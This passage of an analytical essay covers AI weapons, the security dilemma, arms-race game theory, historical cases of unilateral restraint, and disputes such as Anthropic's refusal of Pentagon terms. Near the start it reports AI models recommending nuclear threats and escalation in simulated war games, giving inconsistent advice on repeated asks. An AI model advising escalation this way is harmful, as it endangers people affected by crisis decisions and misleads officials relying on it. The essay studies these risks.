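"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects models to advise decision-makers, as some already do. The games exaggerate the danger in one respect, because a president can reject a model's advice. A president can also see costs that a game leaves out, such as millions of deaths.

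Bad advice could still do harm, because an officer who asks a model once and gets a recommendation to make a nuclear threat may not know that it would have recommended talks on the next try. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation while people remain formally in charge. Asking a model the same question several times would reveal some of the inconsistency, but it would also give people more to read.

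Armies may also use games between AI models to make plans. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no such game should influence military plans or policy without a safety case, which is a documented, inspectable argument that the system is safe for that use. One concern is that a model may act as umpire as well as player. If the umpire describes an ambiguous troop movement as an attack, the players will respond to an attack, and the planners may blame the players for the escalation.

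The experiment most relevant to governments would put experienced officials through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, vary the deadline and the adviser's instructions separately, and record when the officials followed its advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models make such decisions together. Until someone runs such an experiment, the games can show how AI advice might go wrong, but not how likely it is to start a war.

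## How rivals drive each other to arm

Two governments that would both be content with peace can still drive each other to arm. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have such an option. Many of the steps that protect one state make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy that strong could also seize Germany's trade and colonies.

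The border drones create the same problem. The defender buys a few hundred to stop an invasion. The neighbour sees that they could also support an invasion, so it buys its own. The defender knows it bought its drones only for defence, so it concludes that the neighbour must be planning an attack.

Jervis thought this last mistake made the dilemma much worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest was a sign of guilt. But governments can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so wary of provoking a needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

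The severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

### Attack or defence

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology makes attacking easier or harder than defending. When attacking is easier, a state in a crisis has more reason to strike first. The balance also affects how much states spend on arms in peacetime.

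Suppose the neighbour spends $100 million on attack drones, and each side can offset the other's spending for half as much. The defender spends $50 million, the neighbour responds with $25 million, and total spending levels off at about $200 million. If it instead takes $150 million to offset $100 million, the defender spends $150 million, the next two responses are $225 million and about $340 million, and spending keeps growing until one side runs out of money or gives up.

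Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, so they armed fast and, once war seemed likely, rushed to mobilise first. When the war came, trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender.

Schneier on Security's *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025) compares about $35,000 worth of Ukrainian drones with $7 billion worth of Russian bombers and other aircraft. The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the cost of getting the drones close to the air bases, but the gap is still enormous.

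Autonomous weapons may also make wars easier to start by sparing the attacker's soldiers, as Sacks argued. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues add in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that this danger grows as the weapons improve, even if they harm fewer civilians. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

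In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine extremely expensive. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues criticise most studies of new military technologies for assuming, without testing, that the attacker has the advantage.

AI may not consistently favour either attack or defence. *Swords and Shields* notes that armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon. A swarm of cheap drones might wear down an enemy's air defences so that piloted aircraft can follow, but autonomy can also improve those defences.

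The balance may also shift as the number of drones grows. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to show that increased investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

When two rivals add drones in equal numbers, the number of attackers that get through can rise at first and then fall. Suppose a border has 100 crossing points and each defending drone can close one. The attacker sends each of its drones to a different point without knowing which are closed. With 10 drones on each side, nine attackers get through on average. With 50 on each side, 25 get through. With 90 the average is nine again, and with 100 none get through.

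This result depends on the attacker spreading its drones out. If it sent them all to one point, they could overwhelm the single drone defending it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, treated the effect of drone swarms as an open question, and it still is. But a state should not assume that a hundred thousand drones will succeed in attack because the first few hundred did.

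### Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones

Defenders and attackers often buy the same weapons, so a peaceful state can frighten its rivals by arming, and an aggressive one can arm without revealing its intentions. Diplomats spent much of the period between the world wars trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

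Jervis is less pessimistic. A fort or a fixed gun can keep an enemy out but cannot cross a border. Heavy tanks and large mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through defences, as most countries at the interwar conferences agreed. Whether many other weapons are offensive or defensive depends on the situation. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect its advancing troops.

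The same is true of guns that shoot down drones. A gun fixed to the ground beside an air base threatens nobody across the border, but the same gun on a truck could protect an invading column. The border drones are even harder to classify, because much of what they can do depends on their software. A state under attack may also want offensive weapons. Ukraine had already been invaded when it launched its surprise raid on the Russian bombers deep inside Russia.

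Jervis combines the two questions into four possible worlds. AI weapons do not all belong in the same one:

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose unclear** | Most dangerous: long-range drones that can surprise an enemy | Some danger, but states can respond slowly: short-range drones on a well-defended front |
| **Purpose clear** | Attack is possible, but there is warning: a network able to find every missile submarine | Safest: fixed guns that shoot down drones |

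The submarine example comes from Jervis, though his version did not involve AI. He thought a state could show that it had no wish to attack by not threatening its rival's submarines. The drones' position is a rougher estimate, and a new way of jamming them could change it. If the evidence from Ukraine is a good guide, though, the border drones are closer to the top right than the top left. Jervis thought the top-right world was the most common in history. In that world, a state can usually wait to see what its neighbour does instead of immediately matching every purchase.

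### Two games

Jervis also describes the choice between arming and restraint with two games. In each, two states decide at the same time, and a higher score is better. The scores here are invented:

| Result for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| It arms alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. The rival reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

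This changes if the states play again and again. Suppose each round is a year, and both states follow the same rule: hold back until the other arms, then arm for good. Let *w* be how much a state values the next round compared with this one. Restraint brings 3 in every round. Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. So a state can keep the bargain out of pure self-interest, provided it values next year at least half as much as this one.

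Slow detection makes the bargain much harder to keep. If cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheater gets 5 four times before the other side responds. The condition becomes w⁴ ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.84. A state with a *w* of 0.8 would keep the bargain if its rival could detect cheating within three years, but would cheat if detection took four. A secret change to a drone's software could easily go unnoticed by inspectors or spies for that long.

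A government may also have a low *w* because it expects to lose power or thinks war is coming soon. The threat of later punishment disappears if both sides know which round is last, as in Payne's games with deadlines.

Arming permanently is a harsh punishment for cheating, since a single false report would end the bargain. The two states could instead agree to return to restraint after two rounds of arming. A mistake would then do less damage, but *w* would have to be at least 0.62, rather than 0.5, to deter cheating.

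Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any one of them. If cheating brings only 3.5 instead of 5, restraint can hold when *w*, the weight each state gives the next round relative to the current one, is just 0.2, or about 0.67 if cheating takes four rounds to detect. Even then, repeated play makes restraint possible but not certain, because two states that expect each other to arm will both go on arming.

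The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. When the game is applied to arms, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Each prefers it even to arming alone, perhaps because the weapons are expensive and the state has nothing it wants to seize with them. A state arms only because it fears being the one left without weapons.

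If *s* is the chance that the rival will restrain itself, restraint is worth 4s on average and arming is worth 3s + 2(1 − s). Restraint is better if *s* is above two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60 percent will arm, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint. If it voices its doubts, the rival may grow more suspicious too.

Better defences make restraint less risky. Suppose a state that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0, because it still has piloted drones and guns that can shoot down the rival's drones. Restraint is then better if *s* is above one-half. Jervis likewise argues that states in general can wait and see if they can survive being cheated.

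### Which game are states playing?

Much of the dispute over AI weapons is about which of these games describes the real situation. People who want to build quickly usually assume something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival would most like to be the only one armed, so a friendly gesture would only give it an advantage. People who want limits more often assume a stag hunt, in which the rival is mainly afraid. A limited first step could then succeed by raising each side's estimate of *s* from 60 to 70 percent.

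Whether the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt is the better model probably depends on the rival and the weapon. Russia has invaded Ukraine and China claims Taiwan, so each might gain something by being better armed than its opponent. The prisoner's dilemma therefore seems the better model for drones that could help take territory. Nuclear powers have more of a common interest in avoiding weapons that could make one of them launch its missiles by mistake. The stag hunt may fit those weapons better, although a government that hoped to win a nuclear war would not see it that way.

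Governments can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson discussed what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned that both might decide not to. People who argue that rivals will build AI weapons regardless also leave out that case. They may be right to, but only if there is evidence that the rival would not hold back.

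Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at all mental work. In their starting example, a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the score for both racing to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. A state now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, because it scores 3 either way.

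But on these numbers racing is still the safer choice, because it does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The argument for holding back therefore works only if doing so makes the rival less likely to race, and by a fairly large amount. If the rival would hold back 40 percent of the time when the state races, it would have to hold back more than 60 percent of the time when the state doesn't. The same test applies to a government thinking of giving up the border drones.

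Threats could also change rivals' incentives. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that was getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Attacks would start with covert sabotage and hacking, and might escalate to bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter every power from going ahead with such a project. The main objection is that it could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security might make sabotage and hacking impossible, leaving only missiles, and that a state might fire them because it misjudged what a data centre was doing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed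 rival over seemingly harmless research, though either might take the risk if it expected the other to gain a decisive advantage.

### Is there an AI arms race?

In an arms race, military spending grows unusually fast and each side is responding to the other. Countries that just happen to modernise their weapons at the same time are not in an arms race. The United States, China and Russia are all working on AI weapons, but their efforts fit the definition of an arms race to different degrees.

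American budget plans look most like a race. The roughly $54 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group is 240 times what the group started with. But most of that money is still in doubt, and even the full request is only about 5 percent of the Senate's $1.1 trillion defence bill.

American leaders, including Hegseth, talk about a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. But they also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened controls on selling powerful AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to win.

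China's intentions are harder to judge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia had both said they would begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. China has also drawn major universities into AI weapons work, under a policy of combining military and civilian research. This is a serious programme, but the evidence dates from 2024 and doesn't show how much of the programme is a response to the United States. China publishes little detail about its military spending, so outsiders have no Chinese figure to compare with the $54 billion, and rivals may well overestimate what China spends.

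Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could be doing more in secret. It could also ignore superintelligence and still build large numbers of autonomous drones, so one can infer little about weapons from this evidence.

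Russia has a more immediate reason to arm because it is fighting a war in Ukraine. Its Lancet drones carry American-designed Nvidia processors that help them recognise targets near the end of their flight. Russia would want such weapons for the war even if the United States had none. Its programme still affects other powers, which have to plan for a Russian army with years of experience in drone warfare.

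Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war" but objects to the term "AI arms race". According to Kempkey and colleagues' summary of his 2021 article, he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that states can count, and that military spending on it was growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races. He thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. His point about spending is weaker now, and will be weaker still if Congress approves most of the American request. AI is still a general-purpose technology, but states can count drones, so they could race to build them even if the term doesn't fit AI as a whole.

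Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars speed up the competition between great powers. They think such wars almost certainly help AI weapons develop and spread. By 2024, Ukraine's Avengers software was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. Combat has cut development time for new systems from years to months.

Other countries are learning from the war in Ukraine too. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran's drone designs have been used in combat there, and Iran applies the lessons to weapons for its allies, the Houthis and Hezbollah.

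The second part of their argument is less certain. Armies that see drones succeed in Ukraine buy their own, and their rivals may feel they have to keep up. According to a 2026 RAND report cited by Kempkey and colleagues, cheaper and better uncrewed weapons may favour countries that can produce them in huge numbers. If leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to try to outbuild each other. But some of the buying would probably have happened without the war in Ukraine, and if drones mainly help defenders, buying them would not necessarily make war more likely.

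Kempkey and colleagues cite research showing that war was markedly more likely when the countries in an arms race were already rivals, as the United States and China are. This doesn't prove that the weapons caused the wars, since governments that expect to fight also tend to arm. Kempkey and colleagues call the added risk of a great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", which seems about right.

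At the end of 2026, "security dilemma" is probably a better term than "arms race" for US-Chinese competition over AI weapons. The United States has requested enough money to start a race but hasn't yet spent most of it, and there is little public evidence of how China is responding. If Congress approves the money and China visibly tries to match it, "arms race" will be the right term.

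## The case against holding back alone, and its record

Many people who want to build AI weapons quickly think China's response to American spending hardly matters. They expect rivals to build the weapons regardless, and they think a state that waits for proof will be too late.

The best-known statement of this view comes from Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. In 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, published *The Technological Republic*, in which they criticize Silicon Valley for making apps instead of helping to defend the country. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, which had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and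 Zamiska write, "Our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates." They argue that somebody will build AI weapons, so the only open questions are who and for what purpose. They also believe that AI-based deterrence is about to replace nuclear deterrence.

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will build the weapons whatever this state does.
2. The weapons give a decisive advantage.
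3. Nothing else the state has can offset that advantage.
4. A state that holds back therefore invites defeat.

Karp and Zamiska assert the first premise and mostly assume the other two. An older essay in Time argues more carefully that *if* autonomous weapons proved decisive, a treaty that disarmed only law-abiding states would be the worst possible outcome.

Much of the criticism of Palantir doesn't address these premises. Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, calls the book a recruitment brochure for a company that wants to be the leading weapons maker of the century. DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called the summary "Technofascism pure!" Palantir would profit if governments accepted its argument, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

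### Will rivals build anyway?

The first premise is well supported, since Russia wants such weapons for the war in Ukraine and China has a large programme of its own. Both countries would be very unlikely to give up all such weapons because the United States did.

But rivals also watch one another. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud describes how Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, pointed to American developments when he called on Russian industry to make weapons that "strike on their own." Gubrud thinks the United States led the race and its rivals followed. One politician's speech is weak evidence for this, since officials who want money for weapons often cite a foreign threat, but it does suggest that American decisions had some effect on Russian ones.

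Even if rivals will build AI weapons regardless, a state that holds back may still reduce how many they build. Suppose a neighbour will build 10,000 drones if the state builds its own and 4,000 if it doesn't. The neighbour builds drones in both cases, but the state faces 6,000 fewer if it holds back. Whether that leaves the state better off depends on how useful its own drones would have been. People who argue that rivals will build regardless seldom estimate how many weapons they would build, or how quickly.

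This premise is also in some tension with the hope of deterring rivals with AI. Deterrence works only if rivals adjust their behaviour to what the United States builds. They might well take American weapons into account when deciding whether to attack and ignore them when deciding what to buy, but that difference needs explaining.

### What a state loses by waiting

The second premise is too broad. Drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine but haven't won the war for either side, and people still choose most of the targets. An autonomous weapon might be decisive against an army that can't jam it or shoot it down, but a nuclear power with a second-strike capability is much harder to defeat.

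Whether the third premise holds depends on the state. A state with artillery, piloted drones and automated air defences may be able to hold its border, but a small country that has none of these and faces a large neighbour has more reason to worry.

Time matters as well, because a state that holds back can change its mind. Let *b* be the time a rival takes to build enough weapons to matter, *d* the time the state takes to notice, and *r* the time it then needs to field an answer. Holding back is safe as long as

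d + r ≤ b

Suppose the rival needs 24 months to field a weapon and the state needs 15 months to respond. If the state notices after six months, it has three months to spare. If the rival hides its work in a software update and the state notices only after 12 months, the state will be exposed for three months.

A state can shorten *r* by continuing its research and keeping its factory open. If it renounces the weapon for good, scraps the factory and lets the engineers go, *r* may be several years. The argument from rivals' behaviour is therefore much stronger against permanent renunciation than against a pause.

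Permanent renunciation also requires more confidence that the rival will match it than a one-year pause does. Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival matches its restraint. If the rival doesn't, the state loses 2 from a pause or 40 from renunciation. The pause is worth trying if the chance of a match is above one in six (2/12), while renunciation needs a chance above 80 percent (40/50). Renunciation may also be less likely to bring a match, because a rival that already has the benefit has less reason to give anything in return.

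Supporters of rapid building can reply that pauses tend to last. Budgets move elsewhere, good engineers leave, and a government that has praised its own restraint finds it embarrassing to end it. A state that resumes after a year may also be more than a year behind, because its army has had no practice. These are fair points, and they raise the loss from a pause above 2. It would have to be much higher to come close to the loss from giving the weapon up.

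### Osgood's first steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for such limited steps during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that frightened rivals discount each other's promises, so one of them has to act first and keep acting until the other believes it. He called the scheme graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state that follows it would:

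1. announce in public what it will do and when, and explain that it wants to reduce tension;
2. choose a step that the rival can check and that is too small to endanger the state if the rival ignores it;
3. invite the rival to respond in kind, without demanding a promise first;
4. carry out the step on schedule, and take more small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing;
5. take larger steps if the rival responds, and resist firmly if it tries to take advantage.

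The state keeps, throughout, its second-strike capability and enough conventional forces to defend itself. Osgood offered the scheme as an alternative to unilateral disarmament.

A state with person-hunting drones might announce that from March it will keep them 20 kilometres from the border, and invite the neighbour to send observers. In June it might store half of them in a depot that satellites can see. If the neighbour pulls back its own drones, the state could propose a wider strip. If the neighbour instead moves troops into the gap, the state would bring its drones back, and its artillery would have been in place throughout.

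The fourth rule is the hardest to follow. A government that gets no response to its first step will face critics at home who ask why it is taking a second. Osgood argued for persisting because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss a single gesture as a trick or propaganda.

A rival may be right to discount a step that requires no sacrifice, because an aggressive state would take it just as readily. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that a reassuring step must require enough sacrifice to put off a state with aggressive plans, but not so much that a peaceful state won't risk it. With AI weapons, that range may be narrow. A state gives up little by keeping an operator in charge of each attack, and its rivals can barely see that it is doing so. Scrapping its drones would be easier for them to see, but could be dangerous.

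### Steps that rivals matched

Osgood had a recent example. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the American government treated the announcement as propaganda and went ahead with its own tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year while the two countries and Britain negotiated. After a final round of tests, all three had stopped by early November.

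The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each promised to stop testing nuclear weapons, and none of them tested for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within a day or so. By early November it had tested more than 50 weapons, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded, so it must have been preparing for months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test but needed until April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere.

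Critics of restraint cite this as proof that a rival will use a pause to get ahead. President Kennedy drew much the same conclusion and said in 1962 that the United States would not offer another moratorium without inspection. But the pause had restricted only tests. The United States kept an arsenal several times the size of the Soviet one, so the surprise did not expose it to defeat. Its real mistake was letting its test preparations lapse, which made *r* longer than necessary.

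In June 1963 Kennedy tried again, announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the "Kennedy experiment" and treated it as support for ideas like Osgood's. That support is weaker than it looks, because the three governments had already agreed to hold talks and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn.

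Governments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. That made *d* close to zero once the Soviet Union resumed testing, though not while it was preparing to. Nothing similar reveals a change in a drone's software. A state that wanted to copy the test moratorium would do better to pause something visible, such as live exercises with large swarms.

The most successful case came at the end of the Cold War. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service, far faster than negotiators could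 have drafted a treaty.

Both leaders had reasons to want this anyway. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, his country was breaking up, and neither government wanted short-range warheads scattered among units that might not obey Moscow. The American shells in Germany had also lost most of their purpose once Soviet forces started to leave. There were no inspections, so each side had to trust much of what the other said. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and Russia still has more than a thousand short-range warheads by Western estimates.

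AI weapons are in nearly the opposite position. They are new, armies expect more from them every year, and relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing are bad. The 1991 initiatives are a better guide to weapons that the governments holding them fear, and automated nuclear launch is probably the best candidate. A government that already thinks such a system is too dangerous gives up little by renouncing it first.

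### Promises that rivals broke or ignored

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its working arsenal over the next few years and limited its research to defence. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has no provision for inspections.

The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation set up shortly after the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,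 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

This is the best evidence for the first premise, because the rival built anyway and *d* was more than 15 years. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence made this worse by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret US programme.

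Yet the United States was not defeated or even seriously threatened as a result, because the other premises did not hold. Germs are slow, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, so losing them mattered little to American commanders. Nixon could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Keeping the American arsenal might not have stopped the Soviet programme, and it would have made a treaty less likely.

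Biological weapons resemble AI weapons in that it is hard to check whether a state has given them up. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, much as a drone factory can load software that lets drones work without an operator. But armies find drones much more useful than biological weapons. A state that renounced drones would need something to replace them, as Nixon had nuclear weapons to rely on when he gave up biological ones.

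The United States gave up even less in a more recent promise. In April 2022 it said it would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces in orbit. The United States kept its missiles and could still jam satellites or test the missiles without hitting anything. In December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on states to make the same commitment, and a few dozen went on to make it. Russia and China voted against it.

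Nobody destroyed a satellite this way over the next three years, but that is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia each carried out one between 2007 and 2021, or four in 15 years. At that rate, there would be about a 45 percent chance (e⁻⁰·⁸) of a three-year gap even without the pledge. The pledge is still a useful model because it limited an act that anyone with a good radar can see. A state could similarly promise to keep autonomous craft a certain distance from another country's border or missile submarines, although that country would probably not want to confirm where its submarines were.

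Landmines are the closest parallel to autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it, without an operator deciding to attack that person. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 banned such mines but allows versions that a soldier sets off by command, and many campaigners want a similar rule for drones. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

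Several of Russia's neighbours therefore gave up a weapon that Russia kept. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid enormous minefields there, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, also a member, said in 2025 that it would stop applying the treaty, though its terms bar withdrawal during a war. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

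These departures support the critics in that Russia did not follow its neighbours' example in more than a decade, and the neighbours came to think that the mines were worth more than the treaty. But the departures are poor evidence that restraint invited an attack. Russia did not invade any of the five, and it had much larger reasons for invading Ukraine than a shortage of mines. The treaty also allowed all of these states to keep anti-tank mines.

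The exits also show that restraint is only partly reversible. A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but Finland could not get back the million mines it had destroyed, though it can make new ones fairly quickly because mines are simple. A state that had given up autonomous drones for 13 years would find it much harder to catch up, so it would be wise to keep its designs and engineers while it holds back.

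### Ukraine's warheads

Advocates of arming often cite the nuclear weapons that Ukraine gave up. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. It agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia, and the last left in 1996. In return it received fuel for its power stations, American money to help dismantle the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

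People still dispute whether Ukraine had a deterrent to give up. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles in 1994. But Ukrainian forces controlled the sites, the government claimed to own the warheads, and Ukrainian factories had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes. Even then, they would have had to maintain the warheads without the Russian plants that serviced them, and the missiles were designed to hit the United States.

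The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. His argument looks much better since Russia's 2022 invasion, which a working arsenal might well have deterred. But Ukraine was a poor new country that needed Western help, and both Moscow and Washington were determined to disarm it. Trying to take control of the warheads might have left it isolated or provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s.

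Ukraine gave up its warheads in exchange for money and promises, not in the hope that Russia would give up its own. The promises did not protect Ukraine, and the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend it. A state asked to give up AI weapons should examine closely what it will get in return, particularly if its rival keeps its own.

The case is less helpful as evidence about the weapons themselves, because no drone deters an invader the way a nuclear warhead does. The dispute over the codes may be more relevant. A country that relies on autonomous drones from a foreign supplier could find that it never fully controlled them, because the supplier can change the software or switch it off.

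### When a company refuses

Suppliers inside a country can also hold back by refusing to help with weapons, but a competitor may take the work.

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and dozens resigned. That June, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, but said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google also declined to renew the Maven contract.

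Google's refusal did not stop Project Maven. Palantir took it over, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes. Maven grew into the targeting system that the US military uses today, and DW reports that it supplied data for numerous air strikes in the war against Iran.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a shorter set that has no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Responsible AI* mentions "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and says that democracies should lead it, which is a milder form of Palantir's argument. A year later, more than 100 Google workers asked for new limits on military use of the company's Gemini models, Fortune (2026) reported.

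Their letter came during a much larger dispute. Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks under contracts that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials said they might otherwise blacklist the company and use government authority to force it to hand over the technology.

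Anthropic refused on February 26. Its chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He objected to the surveillance on principle, but his main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. The refusal on weapons is therefore a pause that depends on the technology improving rather than on what rivals do.

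Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Parnell said Anthropic's limits could endanger operations and troops. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mostly about who decides. The Pentagon holds that the law and elected officials set the limits on military force, and a supplier shouldn't add its own. Amodei agreed that the department makes the military decisions, but he would not sell his product for a use he thought unsafe. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so allowing "all lawful purposes" would have left their use to the Pentagon's own rules, which it can change.

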